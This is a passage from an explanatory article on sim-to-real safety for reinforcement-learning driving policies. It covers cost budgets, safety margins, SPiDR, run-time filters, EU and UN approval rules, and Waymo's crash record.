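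Paired runs can replace the assumed limit with a measured one. In *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, Qin, Hashemi and colleagues (2023) apply conformal prediction to the distance between the paths of two systems, and their test cases include an autonomous vehicle. Suppose a developer ranks 199 paired drives by how far the real car strays from the simulated one, and the 190th smallest distance is 30 centimetres. If the simulated car always clears every obstacle by 50 centimetres, the real car has at least a 95% probability of clearing them by at least 20 centimetres on the next drive. This is probably the most useful of these bounds for driving, because the developer doesn't need to know L or ε. But it still allows a 5% chance that the real car strays further, which is 250 times the budget of one crash in 5,000 trips, and it requires real drives with the policy whose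 safety is in question.

Tangri and Calliess avoid this last problem by using real drives from an older policy that is known to be safe. They use importance sampling, weighting each drive by how likely the new policy would have been to take the same actions, relative to the old one. The new policy may drive on real roads only if an upper confidence limit on its reweighted cost is below the budget. A poor simulator can't invalidate this test, although it will produce more policies that fail it. The method met its cost limits on three simulated benchmarks, including a running robot and a small grid world, with a second simulator used in place of the real world.

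The weights are a serious obstacle for driving because they multiply at every step. If the new policy is 1% more likely than the old one to take each action in a 300-step drive, the weight of that drive is about 20. If it is 10% more likely, the weight is 2.6 trillion. Suppose the weights never exceed 20, a crash counts once as a cost of 1, the limit is one crash per 5,000 drives, and the policy crashes half that often. Tangri and Calliess's formula still requires at least 1.2 million drives on average to show with 95% confidence that the policy meets the limit. They name the amount of data needed as the method's main limitation.

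### Changing traffic and missing variables

All these guarantees assume that the real world stays as it was when the developer measured it, but other drivers may change their behavior in response to a new policy. If a new version brakes earlier for cars that cut in, people may learn to cut in more often, and the errors recorded with the old version would then no longer apply.

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) handles this by widening the conformal margin each time the policy changes. The extra width is the size of the change multiplied by an upper bound on how strongly other road users react to it. If a change of one unit can shift their paths by at most two metres, a change of half a unit adds one metre to the margin. The rule is sensible, but the bound is hard to find for human drivers, and a one-metre margin on each side could stop a car from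 using a narrow street.

A bound can also fail because the model leaves something out. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) describes each environment by a list of numbers. It proves that the real cost is at most the budget plus a constant times the error in estimating those numbers. The proof assumes that the list can describe the real environment and that the trained policy meets its budget there, which is most of what a developer wants to establish. If the list includes tyre grip but not a loose trailer on the car ahead, even perfect estimates of its numbers won't reveal the danger.

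Sensor errors need a separate term in the bound. The term Mahajan and Zhang add grows with the difference between simulated and real observations and with how sharply the policy reacts to such differences. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) similarly bounds how far perception errors can change the actions of a camera-based driving policy, but it doesn't bound the resulting cost. That cost depends on the car's surroundings, since a slight change in steering that may be harmless on an empty road could kill a nearby cyclist.

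Mahajan and Zhang also assume that two different states never produce the same observation. They consider this realistic for many camera views, but the assumption routinely fails in traffic. A lorry hiding a cyclist can look exactly like a lorry with nobody behind it, and the right speed for passing depends on whether the cyclist is there.

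## Setting a cost budget that allows for the gap

A developer who can't prove how large the reality gap is can still allow for it by training to a stricter limit than the real one. This safety margin is easier to set on a cost budget than on a crash penalty, because the budget is already expressed as a crash rate.

A fixed penalty can also lead to very different crash rates in different traffic. Suppose the penalty is 100 points, and a brisk policy has a return of 10 before penalties and a cautious one has a return of 8. In light traffic they crash on 1% and 0.5% of drives, so training favours the brisk policy by 9 to 7.5. In heavy traffic they crash on 2.9% and 1%, and the brisk policy still scores higher, by 7.1 to 7. With a budget of 2%, the algorithm would raise the penalty in heavy traffic until the average crash rate fell to 2%, and the developer would not have to guess the right penalty.

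Kamran, Simão and colleagues made this case for cars merging into traffic in *A Modern Perspective on Safe Automated Driving for Different Traffic Dynamics* (2022). They varied how likely other drivers were to cooperate and showed that a reward function designed for one kind of traffic might not produce the best behaviour in another. Their constrained policies stayed safe and efficient without retuning of the reward.

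But the budget limits only simulated crashes. If real traffic is twice as dangerous as the simulation, a policy that exactly meets a 2% budget in training will crash on 4% of real drives.

### From a real target to a budget

Suppose the target is one crash per million kilometres (a round number, not an official target) and each training episode covers 2 kilometres. A million kilometres then contain 500,000 episodes, so

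d = 1/500,000 = 0.000002 crashes per episode

The zero-failure rule requires 3.00/0.000002 = 1.5 million episodes without a crash, or 3 million kilometres, to show with 95% confidence that a policy meets this budget. Gigaflow can simulate that distance in 25 minutes. A simulator that renders camera images in real time, with the car driving at 50 kilometres per hour, would need almost seven years on one computer. Either test would show only that the policy meets the budget in that simulator.

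Discounting can unintentionally loosen the budget. At 50 kilometres per hour and ten steps a second, a 2-kilometre episode has 1,440 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, a crash that is equally likely at any step keeps about 7% of its weight on average. If the developer applies the budget of 0.000002 to the discounted cost, the policy can crash about 14 times as often as intended. The developer can correct this by dividing the budget by 14 or by counting crashes without discounting.

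Such a small budget also gives the algorithm very little to learn from. Suppose each update uses 1,000 episodes. A policy exactly on budget has a crash in about one update out of 500, and the crash rate measured in that update is 500 times the budget. In the other updates, the measured rate is zero and the algorithm lowers the crash penalty slightly. The developer may therefore need to make dangerous situations more frequent and reweight them, or budget for an event more common than a crash.

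Published budgets are far looser. *CRLLK* (Gao, Singh and colleagues, 2025) trained a small robot car to keep its lane, with a budget of 0.02 collisions per episode. That is 10,000 times the figure above, and the gap per kilometre is even larger because laps of a model track are much shorter than 2 kilometres. *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used MetaDrive, a simulator that assembles random road maps, and gave no number for its budget. The last two tasks in the table, a simple robot that must avoid hazards and a car that follows human-driven traffic, come from *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*.

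| Task | What the cost covers | Budget per episode | Average in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target above | crashes | 0.000002 | – |
| Lane keeping (Gao and colleagues) | collisions | 0.02 | 0.05 and 0.17 |
| Road driving (Hu and colleagues) | collisions and lane departures | not stated | 1.31 |
| Hazard avoidance | contacts and time in hazard zones | 10 | 9.5 |
| Following traffic | unsafe driving | 20 | 14.0 |

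The costs measure different things, so a budget of 20 doesn't mean 20 crashes. Benchmarks also have good reason to set loose budgets, because they exist to compare algorithms. Tangri and Calliess say they chose each limit to restrict the policy. A limit of one event in 500,000 episodes would make most comparisons too slow to run. But a good result on these benchmarks shows that an algorithm can keep its average cost near a limit that policies constantly break, which is a different skill from avoiding a very rare crash.

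### Ways to add a margin

Suppose a developer tests one policy in 100 simulators with different settings. The policy has 1 crash per million episodes in 90 of them, 2 in six others and 20 in the remaining four, which have icy roads. The real budget is 2 per million. Whether the policy passes depends on the kind of margin the developer uses.

| Margin | Condition | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
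| None | average ≤ d | 1.82 and 2 | pass |
| Fixed amount, m = 0.5 | average ≤ d − m | 1.82 and 1.5 | fail |
| Measured ratio, k = 4 | average ≤ d/k | 1.82 and 0.5 | fail |
| Quantile | 95th percentile ≤ d | 2 and 2 | pass |
| Worst tail (CVaR) | average of the worst 5% ≤ d | 16.4 and 2 | fail |
| Worst simulator (robust CMDP) | maximum ≤ d | 20 and 2 | fail |

**A fixed amount** is the simplest margin. Tangri and Calliess's formula implies that a policy meets its real limit if the margin is at least as large as a bound on the gap (plus a small allowance for cutting long drives short). For rare crashes this is usually impossible, because the margin can't exceed the budget. The budget is 0.000002, and even the smaller of the allowances worked out in the previous section, 0.099, is about 50,000 times that.

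**A measured ratio** compares real and simulated crash rates. If the real car crashes four times as often, the developer divides the budget by four. If it crashes half as often, the developer doubles it, so this margin can also correct for a simulator that produces too many crashes. But crash counts are usually too small to give a reliable ratio. With eight real crashes and two simulated ones over equal distances, the ratio is 4, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 39.

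Training can also change the ratio. Suppose the policy has four real crashes per million kilometres, and the simulator reproduces only one of them because the other three involve cyclists, which it doesn't model. The developer trains until the simulated rate falls from 1 to 0.25, expecting the real rate to fall from 4 to 1. The real rate falls only to 3.25, because the training didn't reduce crashes with cyclists, and the ratio rises from 4 to 13.

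A quantile ignores how bad the results beyond it are. In the example, the policy would still pass if it crashed on every icy episode. The developer also has to take the quantile over simulators, not over single drives. A single drive has either no crash or one, so the 95th percentile is zero for any policy that crashes on fewer than 5% of its drives.

**CVaR**, or conditional value at risk, fixes the first problem by averaging everything in the worst tail. It adds little when it is computed over single drives and the cost is a crash flag. When crashes are rare, all of them fall in the worst 5% of drives, so the tail average is 20 times the crash rate, and using it is the same as dividing the budget by 20. CVaR is more useful for a graded cost, where it gives extra weight to severe crashes. When CVaR is computed over simulators, the result depends on how many of each kind the developer includes.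 With one icy simulator in the example instead of four, the tail average drops from 16.4 to 5.6, although the policy is just as dangerous on ice.

*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* describes a policy that adjusts its caution during deployment. A network predicts the range of costs an action may lead to, and at first the policy judges actions by the upper tail of that range. As the car gathers data about its surroundings, the policy considers more of the range and drives less cautiously. The researchers use simulations to set how fast this happens, so an error in those simulations could make the policy relax too soon.

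A robust CMDP requires the policy to meet its budget in the worst simulator that the developer considers plausible. One far-fetched simulator can then determine how the car drives everywhere. If one simulator has black ice that the car can't detect, the car has to crawl on every cold road. Robust CMDPs are also hard to solve because, according to As and colleagues, the simulator that is worst for cost may not be the one that is worst for reward.

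### Adding a cost where simulators disagree

All the margins above apply to a policy's total cost. SPiDR, the training algorithm of As and colleagues, instead adds a cost in the particular situations where simulators make different predictions. The name is short for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization", and the algorithm changes ordinary domain randomization in only one place:

1. Draw many simulators with random settings and let the policy drive in each one.
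2. At every step, give the current state and action to n further simulators, and record the next state that each predicts.
3. Calculate the variance of each state variable across the predictions, and add up the variances to get v(s, a).
4. Replace the cost c(s, a) with c(s, a) + w × v(s, a), where w is the pessimism weight.
5. Train the policy with any CMDP algorithm to keep the new total within the budget.

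Suppose three simulators with different tyre grip predict a car's speed after it brakes. For gentle braking they predict 9.9, 10 and 10.1 metres per second, with a variance of 0.0067. For hard braking on a bend they predict 8, 10 and 12, with a variance of 2.67. Multiplying each variance by w = 0.1 gives an added cost of 0.0007 for gentle braking and 0.27 for hard braking, whereas a fixed margin would be the same for both. The policy can avoid most of the added cost by slowing down before the bend, and its driving on straight roads should change little.

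The choice of units affects which disagreements matter in the formula. Measuring speed in kilometres per hour instead of metres per second, for example, multiplies its variance by 13. Random behaviour by simulated drivers, if there is any, also adds to the variance, because it makes the predictions differ in busy traffic even when all the simulators have identical settings.

In three simulated robot tasks, eight or more extra simulators were enough to keep the cost within budget, and using up to 32 made training only slightly longer.

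#### Choosing the pessimism weight

To set the weight, As and colleagues first record the typical size of v in simulation, then choose a range of weights that make the added cost about as large as the ordinary cost of a violation. They then test on the real system, starting with the largest weight and lowering it until the real cost is close to the budget. They call the method "zero-shot" because it needs no real data before the first deployment. That is accurate if the first weight is large enough, but choosing it takes prior knowledge of how good the simulator is, and the later tuning uses real trials. Tangri and Calliess similarly report that they had to tune SPiDR's penalty for each environment in their own comparison.

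The last step suits a robot whose cost is easy to measure in a few trials. For a car with a budget of 0.000002 crashes per trip, even a few thousand trials would not show whether the real crash rate was close to the budget. Each reduction in the weight would also put a less cautious policy on the road.

#### The race car and the quadruped

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a target without hitting three obstacles or leaving its arena. The cost of overlapping an obstacle rose with the car's kinetic energy, so harder impacts counted more. The training simulator did not model the forces between the tyres and the ground. They ran each policy in five trials on the real car.

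The other robot, a four-legged Unitree Go1, had to follow commands to walk and turn. It incurred a cost whenever a joint entered the outer quarter of its range, where its legs could collide with each other. Each policy had ten real-world trials.

In both experiments, ordinary domain randomization met the budget in simulation but greatly exceeded it in reality, while SPiDR met it in both. The race car also did its task better with SPiDR, because the other policy often drove too fast and overshot the target. The quadruped performed about equally well with either method. RAMU, an earlier method that trains in one simulator and uses a risk measure to allow for errors, followed the commands in only about 12% of trials and fell in the rest. The researchers suggest that RAMU did poorly because it trained without randomized simulators, so the result doesn't show how risk measures alone compare with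 disagreement penalties.

The researchers also tried a fixed margin on the race car, lowering the training budget to 7.5 and then to 0. This reduced the real cost, but not enough. At a budget of 0, the algorithm failed to find a policy that met the limit even in simulation, so the failure was partly due to the algorithm rather than the idea of a margin. Still, a developer can always raise the pessimism weight but can't lower a budget below zero. In a simulated version of the task, ordinary domain randomization also went over budget, even after the researchers widened the range of one throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9.

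These results are encouraging for average costs, but there were too few trials to learn much about rare events. If each trial had a one-in-five chance of going badly wrong, there would still be a 33% chance of seeing no such failure in five trials.

#### Errors that all the simulators share

Simulators can all be wrong in the same way. If none of them contains a cyclist behind the lorry, their predictions can match and the added cost is then zero. The proof behind SPiDR allows for this by bounding the true error with a multiple of v plus some further terms, one of which represents mismatch that remains however many simulators the developer adds. The bound assumes that reality is close to the average of the randomized simulators.

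The small-gap example from As and colleagues, described in the previous section, shows how little the disagreement may reveal. The more rewarding choice leads to the costly state in 51% of simulated runs and 52% of real ones. Suppose the safer choice leads there in 50% of simulated runs and 51% of real ones. If the two possible outcomes are one unit apart, the variance is 0.2499 for the more rewarding choice and 0.25 for the safer one. The penalty is practically the same for both, so it can tighten the budget but can't steer the policy toward the safer choice.

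Simulators may also disagree when there is no danger, for example about how far a car slides in an empty car park. As and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may avoid high-reward situations that are safe in reality but uncertain in simulation.

### Constrained policies for driving

Constrained training has clearly reduced crashes in driving simulators, but often without meeting the stated budget. Gao and colleagues compared two constrained versions of their lane-keeping policy with two versions trained on a fixed reward. The constrained policies had 0.17 and 0.05 collisions per episode, and the others had 0.38 and 0.34. The constrained policies also covered more distance, but both exceeded the budget of 0.02.

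They then ran their policy on a real Duckiebot, a small robot car with a camera, on three track layouts, including one with obstacles. They report that it adapted to the different lighting and drove smoothly, but they give no count of real collisions. The demonstration therefore shows that the policy could drive the real robot, but not whether it collided more or less often than in simulation.

Hu and colleagues combined a limit on total cost with a network that predicts whether the car will stay safe for the next five steps. On 20 unfamiliar MetaDrive maps, their policy reached its destination in 91% of episodes and averaged 1.31 collisions or lane departures per episode, compared with 15.25 for the same learning algorithm without constraints. This is a large improvement, but more than one unsafe event per episode is still a very poor record, even on maps with frequent accident scenes and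 obstacles.

Uddin, Raza and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Policy Transfer for Safety-Aware End-to-End Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy in one simulated CARLA town and adapted it to another, where it had 0.005 collisions per kilometre, or 5,000 per million kilometres. In a third town, the policy drove without adaptation and had a collision rate of 0.000 per kilometre. Because that figure is rounded to three decimals, the actual rate could be as high as 500 per million kilometres. They list transfer to real cars as future work.

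*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* gives the most direct comparison of margins in driving, but its "deployment" is also simulated, in 64 environments with conditions outside those used for training. The budget was 20 for driving and 10 for avoiding hazards.

| Method | Driving: cost | Driving: reward | Hazards: cost | Hazards: reward |
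|---|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 31.0 | 284 | 29.6 | 91 |
| Domain randomization | 21.6 | 405 | 35.9 | 83 |
| Training against disturbed observations | 27.8 | 366 | 24.1 | 13 |
| SPiDR | 18.5 | 280 | 11.2 | 43 |
| Adaptive tail | 16.8 | 365 | 8.9 | 50 |

Only the paper's own method, the adaptive tail, met both budgets. SPiDR met the driving budget and narrowly missed the other. This is a useful check on the results reported by SPiDR's inventors, though its performance depends on how well the researchers tuned the weight. The adaptive tail's driving cost of 16.8 is an average with a reported spread of 3.3, so some runs probably exceeded 20. The adaptive tail also had the advantage of learning about each environment as it drove, which a fixed policy can't do.

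The published evidence on full-size cars is very thin. None of these projects trained a policy to a crash budget in simulation and then measured its crash rate in a real car, though robotaxi companies may well train to cost budgets. *Sim2Real-AD* comes closest. It put a CARLA-trained policy in a Ford E-Transit van, but it trained the policy with a reward and no cost budget. The van completed 18 of 20 trials following another vehicle, 16 of 20 avoiding fixed obstacles and 15 of 20 at a stop sign, where a safety driver intervened in four trials. All the tests took place on one day at low speed, and the researchers call them a proof of concept.

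### What excessive caution costs

A budget can be so strict that no useful policy meets it. The original brisk policy has a return of 10 and crashes on 4% of drives, while the cautious one has a return of 8 and crashes on 1%. If a margin cuts the budget to 0.5%, even the cautious policy exceeds it, so the algorithm keeps raising the crash penalty. At 800 points, driving cautiously scores 8 − 0.01 × 800 = 0, the same as staying parked. The best solution is then to drive cautiously on half of all trips and stay parked on the rest, which meets the budget exactly but has an average return of only 4.

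Trained policies do something similar. In the hazard task, SPiDR sometimes stopped the robot completely, which kept the cost down but reduced the reward. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, one standard constrained algorithm had 1.57 unsafe events per episode, similar to the 1.31 for their own method given the variation between runs. But it reached the destination in only 27% of episodes, compared with 91% for their method and 71% for the unconstrained policy. The van tests used a separate category, "stagnation", for trials where the vehicle stayed safe but drove too hesitantly to finish in time.

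Too much caution can also cause collisions. At roundabouts and intersections, Hu and colleagues' policy had slightly more unsafe events than a less cautious one, because other cars hit it while it was waiting to yield. Some of these collisions may not happen on real roads, since simulated drivers can be worse than real ones at noticing a stopped car. But a real car that waits too long can also block an ambulance or lead impatient drivers to overtake dangerously, and a budget on the car's own collisions doesn't cover either. The developer can add a second budget for blocking traffic, but the stricter the two budgets are, the more likely it is that no policy can meet both.

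A policy can become safer without making less progress. Hu and colleagues' policy had both the highest success rate and the lowest cost in their main comparison, and the race car reached its target more reliably when it drove more slowly. The trade-off between safety and progress becomes severe mainly when a policy has already eliminated the careless crashes and can avoid the rest only by giving up useful driving.

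A developer can also use a smaller margin in training and rely on a test with real data before deployment. In simulated benchmarks, policies that had passed Tangri and Calliess's test earned more reward than SPiDR's. A margin still helps, because by Tangri and Calliess's formulas, doubling the distance between a policy's estimated cost and the limit reduces the real drives needed to approve it by roughly half to three-quarters.

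Each new version tested is another chance for an unsafe policy to pass by luck, so Tangri and Calliess divide a total error probability of 7.5% among all future tests. The simplest version of their scheme gives half of this to the first test, a sixth to the second and a twelfth to the third, so the shares never add up to more than 7.5%, however many updates follow. Later tests therefore need more evidence, but the full method partly offsets this by passing on the unused share when a policy is approved.

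### Checking each action while the car drives

A run-time safety filter is a program that checks each action before the car carries it out and replaces it if it looks dangerous. A simple filter for a stationary obstacle brakes when

distance to the obstacle ≤ vt + v²/(2a)

where v is the car's speed, t is the delay before the brakes act and a is how fast the car can slow down. At 50 kilometres per hour, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the limit is 23 metres. If the policy tries to keep its speed with an obstacle 20 metres ahead, the filter brakes instead, and the car hits the obstacle more slowly than it would have. To avoid the collision altogether, the filter has to act at 23 metres or sooner.

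The main argument for filters is that they don't depend on a simulated crash rate. Engineers can measure t and a on a test track in a few dozen stops, which is much easier than measuring an event that happens once in 500,000 trips. A filter also responds to the car's current situation, whereas a budget limits an average over simulated drives. When nothing is wrong, the filter doesn't change the policy's actions, so the car may lose less performance than it would under a very tight budget.

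But the filter needs accurate information. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 39 metres, and a filter set to 23 metres acts too late. Setting it to 39 metres everywhere would cause unnecessary braking on dry roads. The filter also can't brake for a cyclist the sensors haven't detected, and a false detection can make it brake hard in front of a following car. If the policy never trained with the filter, an intervention may leave the car in a position the policy hasn't learned to handle.

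Learned filters have a mixed record. Hu and colleagues describe SafeDAgger, in which one network predicts whether the main policy's decision is unsafe and, if so, hands control to a backup policy. In their own comparison, Recovery RL, which also switches to a backup policy in dangerous states, reached the destination in 78% of episodes but had 14.18 unsafe events per episode, only slightly fewer than the unconstrained policy's 15.25. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the backup policy, which struggled to learn in the hazardous states where it had to take over. A simple braking rule avoids this problem because it doesn't have to be learned, but braking isn't always the safest response.

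The van in *Sim2Real-AD* had an even simpler protection, a safety layer that limited it to 15 kilometres per hour. Its policy could command speeds up to 35, so the limit reduced the energy of an impact at top speed by 82%. This was a sensible precaution for a first test, but the results reflect the policy, the speed limit and the safety driver together, so they can't show how the policy would have done alone.

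Filters and budgets work well together because they fail in different ways. Under a budget, the policy learns to approach a blind junction slowly, before a filter has anything to detect, while a filter can catch an error that never occurred in training. The developer can train with the filter on and give each intervention a cost, so that the policy doesn't learn to drive fast and rely on the filter to brake.

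Interventions are also frequent enough to measure the gap. Suppose the filter brakes once per 1,000 kilometres in simulation. The developer would then expect about four interventions in 4,000 kilometres of real driving. Twenty would be strong evidence of a gap, but the developer would have to check the recordings to find out whether real traffic is more dangerous than simulated traffic or the filter is braking for things that aren't there.

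## What regulators require of simulation and what road records show

Before a manufacturer can sell an automated vehicle in the European Union, a national authority, or a testing organisation working for it, must examine the manufacturer's safety evidence and decide whether to approve the vehicle type. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for fully automated vehicles that drive within a predefined area, follow a predefined route or park themselves.

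The scheme allows at most 1,500 registrations of each vehicle type a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) opened the way to unlimited numbers of self-parking vehicles but left the rules on simulation unchanged.

### The EU's risk target

The vehicle must be free of "unreasonable risk", which the 2022 regulation defines as more overall risk to occupants and other road users than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable services and situations. The manufacturer chooses its own criteria for showing this. A footnote suggests "an indicative aggregated acceptance criteria of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation", based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars, but the manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the risk is not unreasonable.

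A rate of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour is one death in 10 million hours. At an average of 50 kilometres per hour, that is one death per 500 million kilometres, about 30% of the 2013 US death rate that Kalra and Paddock used. Because the rate is per hour and not per kilometre, a shuttle averaging 20 kilometres per hour could have five times as many deaths per kilometre as a car averaging 100 and still meet the hourly rate.

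At 50 kilometres per hour, the figure is equivalent to a limit of 4 deaths per billion of the 2-kilometre training episodes in the previous section. By the zero-failure rule, confirming that rate on the road would take 30 million hours of driving without a death. A manufacturer can't do that before launch, so it has to rely partly on simulation.

The manufacturer must also show that the vehicle doesn't increase the risk in any safety-relevant type of scenario. This is stricter than a limit on average risk. A car that halved road deaths overall but hit more cyclists than human drivers do would fail this requirement.

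Some scenarios have exact limits. If another vehicle cuts in, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is at least

v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

where v is the difference in speed, β = 6 metres per second squared is the assumed braking, ρ = 0.1 seconds is the delay before braking starts and τ = 0.3 seconds is the time it takes to reach full braking. For a difference of 50 kilometres per hour, the limit is 1.41 seconds. If passengers are standing or not wearing seat belts, the formula assumes gentler braking and the limit is 3.05 seconds.

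These limits apply whatever the weather. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, it would need about 2.6 seconds to avoid the collision by braking alone. A car could therefore pass the test in a simulator that overstates tyre grip, but fail on a real wet road.

### How a manufacturer shows that a simulation is credible

An annex to the regulation describes how to assess a simulation toolchain, meaning all the simulation programs that together support the safety evidence. In outline, the manufacturer has to:

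1. State what the simulation is for, what it assumes and where its limits lie.
2. Check the code for errors, estimate the numerical errors and find out which settings affect the results most.
3. Compare simulated results with physical tests and show that they agree closely enough.
4. Estimate the uncertainty in the inputs, the settings and the structure of the model, and work out how uncertain the results are.
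5. Introduce safety margins that depend on that uncertainty.

The manufacturer records all this in a "simulation handbook". The authority assesses the handbook and may run its own physical tests to check the toolchain.

The annex doesn't specify how close the agreement must be or how large a margin to add. The manufacturer proposes the tolerance and has to justify it. This is reasonable because how much an error matters depends on the situation, but the protection then depends on the authority having enough expertise to reject a poor justification.

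The choice of measurements is also flexible, and the annex lists detection rates, positions, speeds, time to collision and the moment when braking starts as examples. The annex doesn't require the manufacturer to count how many real failures the simulation missed or how many simulated failures were false alarms. A toolchain could therefore reproduce routine driving very accurately and meet its targets without anyone learning whether it reproduces crashes.

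A manufacturer may validate the sensors, the vehicle, the surroundings, the complete system, or several of these. Validating the parts separately may not show which errors matter, as the model car's steering and depth data illustrated.

The annex also expects the validation scenarios to be good enough to show that the toolchain behaves the same way in other scenarios. This is very demanding, because a few dozen braking tests on a dry track can support a claim about other stops on dry surfaces but provide little evidence about how drivers react when an automated car hesitates at a roundabout.

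### Physical tests that simulation can't replace

Type approval can't rest on simulation alone. The authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests, except those that don't apply to the conditions the vehicle is designed for. The track tests cover staying in lane, changing lanes, responding to cut-ins and avoiding pedestrians, cyclists and stationary vehicles. The road tests cover junctions, roundabouts, police officers' instructions and roadworks marked by cones, the kind of hazard behind Waymo's 2026 freeway recalls.

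Some of the tests check for excessive caution, so a policy that had learned to avoid all risk by standing still would fail. The car must not brake harder than 5 metres per second squared for something it can safely drive over, such as a small branch. The tests must also confirm that the car doesn't disrupt traffic, for instance by making too many emergency stops in its lane.

The authority chooses the combinations of speed, road curvature and target position, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to prepare the car for a known list of tests. Fresh scenarios in simulation similarly reveal weaknesses in a policy that did well on familiar ones. A few dozen tests can't establish a crash rate, but they can reveal serious faults. If the manufacturer runs the same tests in simulation, each real run can also be compared with its simulated counterpart.

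### The UN rules

In 2026 the United Nations' vehicle standards forum approved two closely matching texts on automated driving, each under a different international agreement. On 24 June, the EU and countries including the United States, China and Japan voted to establish a Global Technical Regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a record of the negotiations. The regulation takes effect in a country only when that country adopts it into its own law.

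The other text, draft UN Regulation No. 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object, it will take effect after six months, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

Both texts require the manufacturer to provide a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, notes that there is no single performance figure to meet. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gives the general standard as driving at least as well as a competent human. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative, who helped lead the drafting,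 said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks.

A late amendment to the Global Technical Regulation requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In an explanatory proposal from April, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission wrote that assessors could use virtual tests to confirm manufacturers' claims, provided the tests stayed within the toolchain's capabilities. If an assessor uses the manufacturer's own toolchain, the assessor and manufacturer will miss the same errors.

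Regulators are still discussing how far virtual tests could replace physical ones in UN vehicle rules more generally. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the unresolved issues at a workshop on the subject included the qualifications authorities need, levels of credibility, and uncertainties and safety margins. The EU annex leaves much the same details to the manufacturer's judgement.

### The United States

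The United States has no equivalent approval step. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, which mainly cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. Federal law doesn't require a company to prove a crash rate or validate its simulator before it launches a driverless car. NHTSA mostly acts afterwards, by investigating defects and overseeing recalls. In 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems.

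California requires manufacturers to hold a permit to deploy autonomous vehicles. The deployment rules it adopted in 2018 required them to certify that their own tests had shown the vehicles to be safe for public roads, but set no maximum crash rate and no accuracy standard for simulators. The state can restrict a company's operations if problems emerge, as it did when it barred Waymo from freeways.

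The American approach lets companies gather evidence on real roads sooner, but it also exposes the public to a new system before any authority has judged whether the simulation evidence was good enough.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's driverless cars had covered 271 million miles by the end of June 2026. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reports that they were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, with larger differences for pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo puts the overall reduction at 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026).

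If 841 fewer crashes is an 82% reduction, human drivers would have had about 1,026 crashes and Waymo had about 185. The rates are 3.8 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and 0.7 for Waymo. Based on Waymo's 185 crashes, and treating the human figure as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 79% to 85%, so chance alone could not explain the difference.

The human crash rate is the weaker part of the comparison. It would have to be 5.5 times too high to erase Waymo's advantage, which seems unlikely, but it is about five times the national rate of reported injuries in Kalra and Paddock's report. Much of that gap has ordinary explanations. City streets have more crashes per mile than the country as a whole, and a two-car crash that injures one person counts as one injury in the national total but as an injury crash for each car. In earlier comparisons,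 Waymo took its human rates from police records in the areas where it drove and adjusted them for unreported crashes. Each of these steps is reasonable, but together they greatly affect the result.

In an independent study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, compared about 50 million Waymo miles with human driving. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Waymo's rate works out to about 64 crashes, which gives the 68% reduction a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60% to 76%, again treating the human rate as exact. The institute's figure covers different miles and possibly a different set of crashes, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the 82%, but it also favors Waymo.

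Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data on automated vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. Robotaxis can look worse in a comparison because their companies may report light contacts that two human drivers would settle between themselves. Robotaxis can also look better if they avoid bad weather or difficult roads that the data on human drivers include.

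An average can also hide a city where the cars do badly. The Carscoops headline *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) suggests that Austin, Texas, is an exception to the institute's result. Waymo reports an even larger reduction in serious crashes, according to another Carscoops headline, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). Serious crashes are much rarer, so that figure is more sensitive to chance.

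Unlike many simulated scores, a count of every injury crash a car is involved in includes those in which another driver hits the automated car from behind. If Waymo's cars often caused such crashes by braking for no reason, the injuries would appear in the record. But the record would not show a car entering a closed construction lane without hitting anyone.

### Whether the simulator was right

Waymo relies heavily on simulation, and its record is good evidence that a company can do so and still field a fleet safer than human drivers. The record doesn't show how much simulation contributed, because Waymo also uses real-world test driving with trained operators, several kinds of sensor, and limits on where its cars may go.

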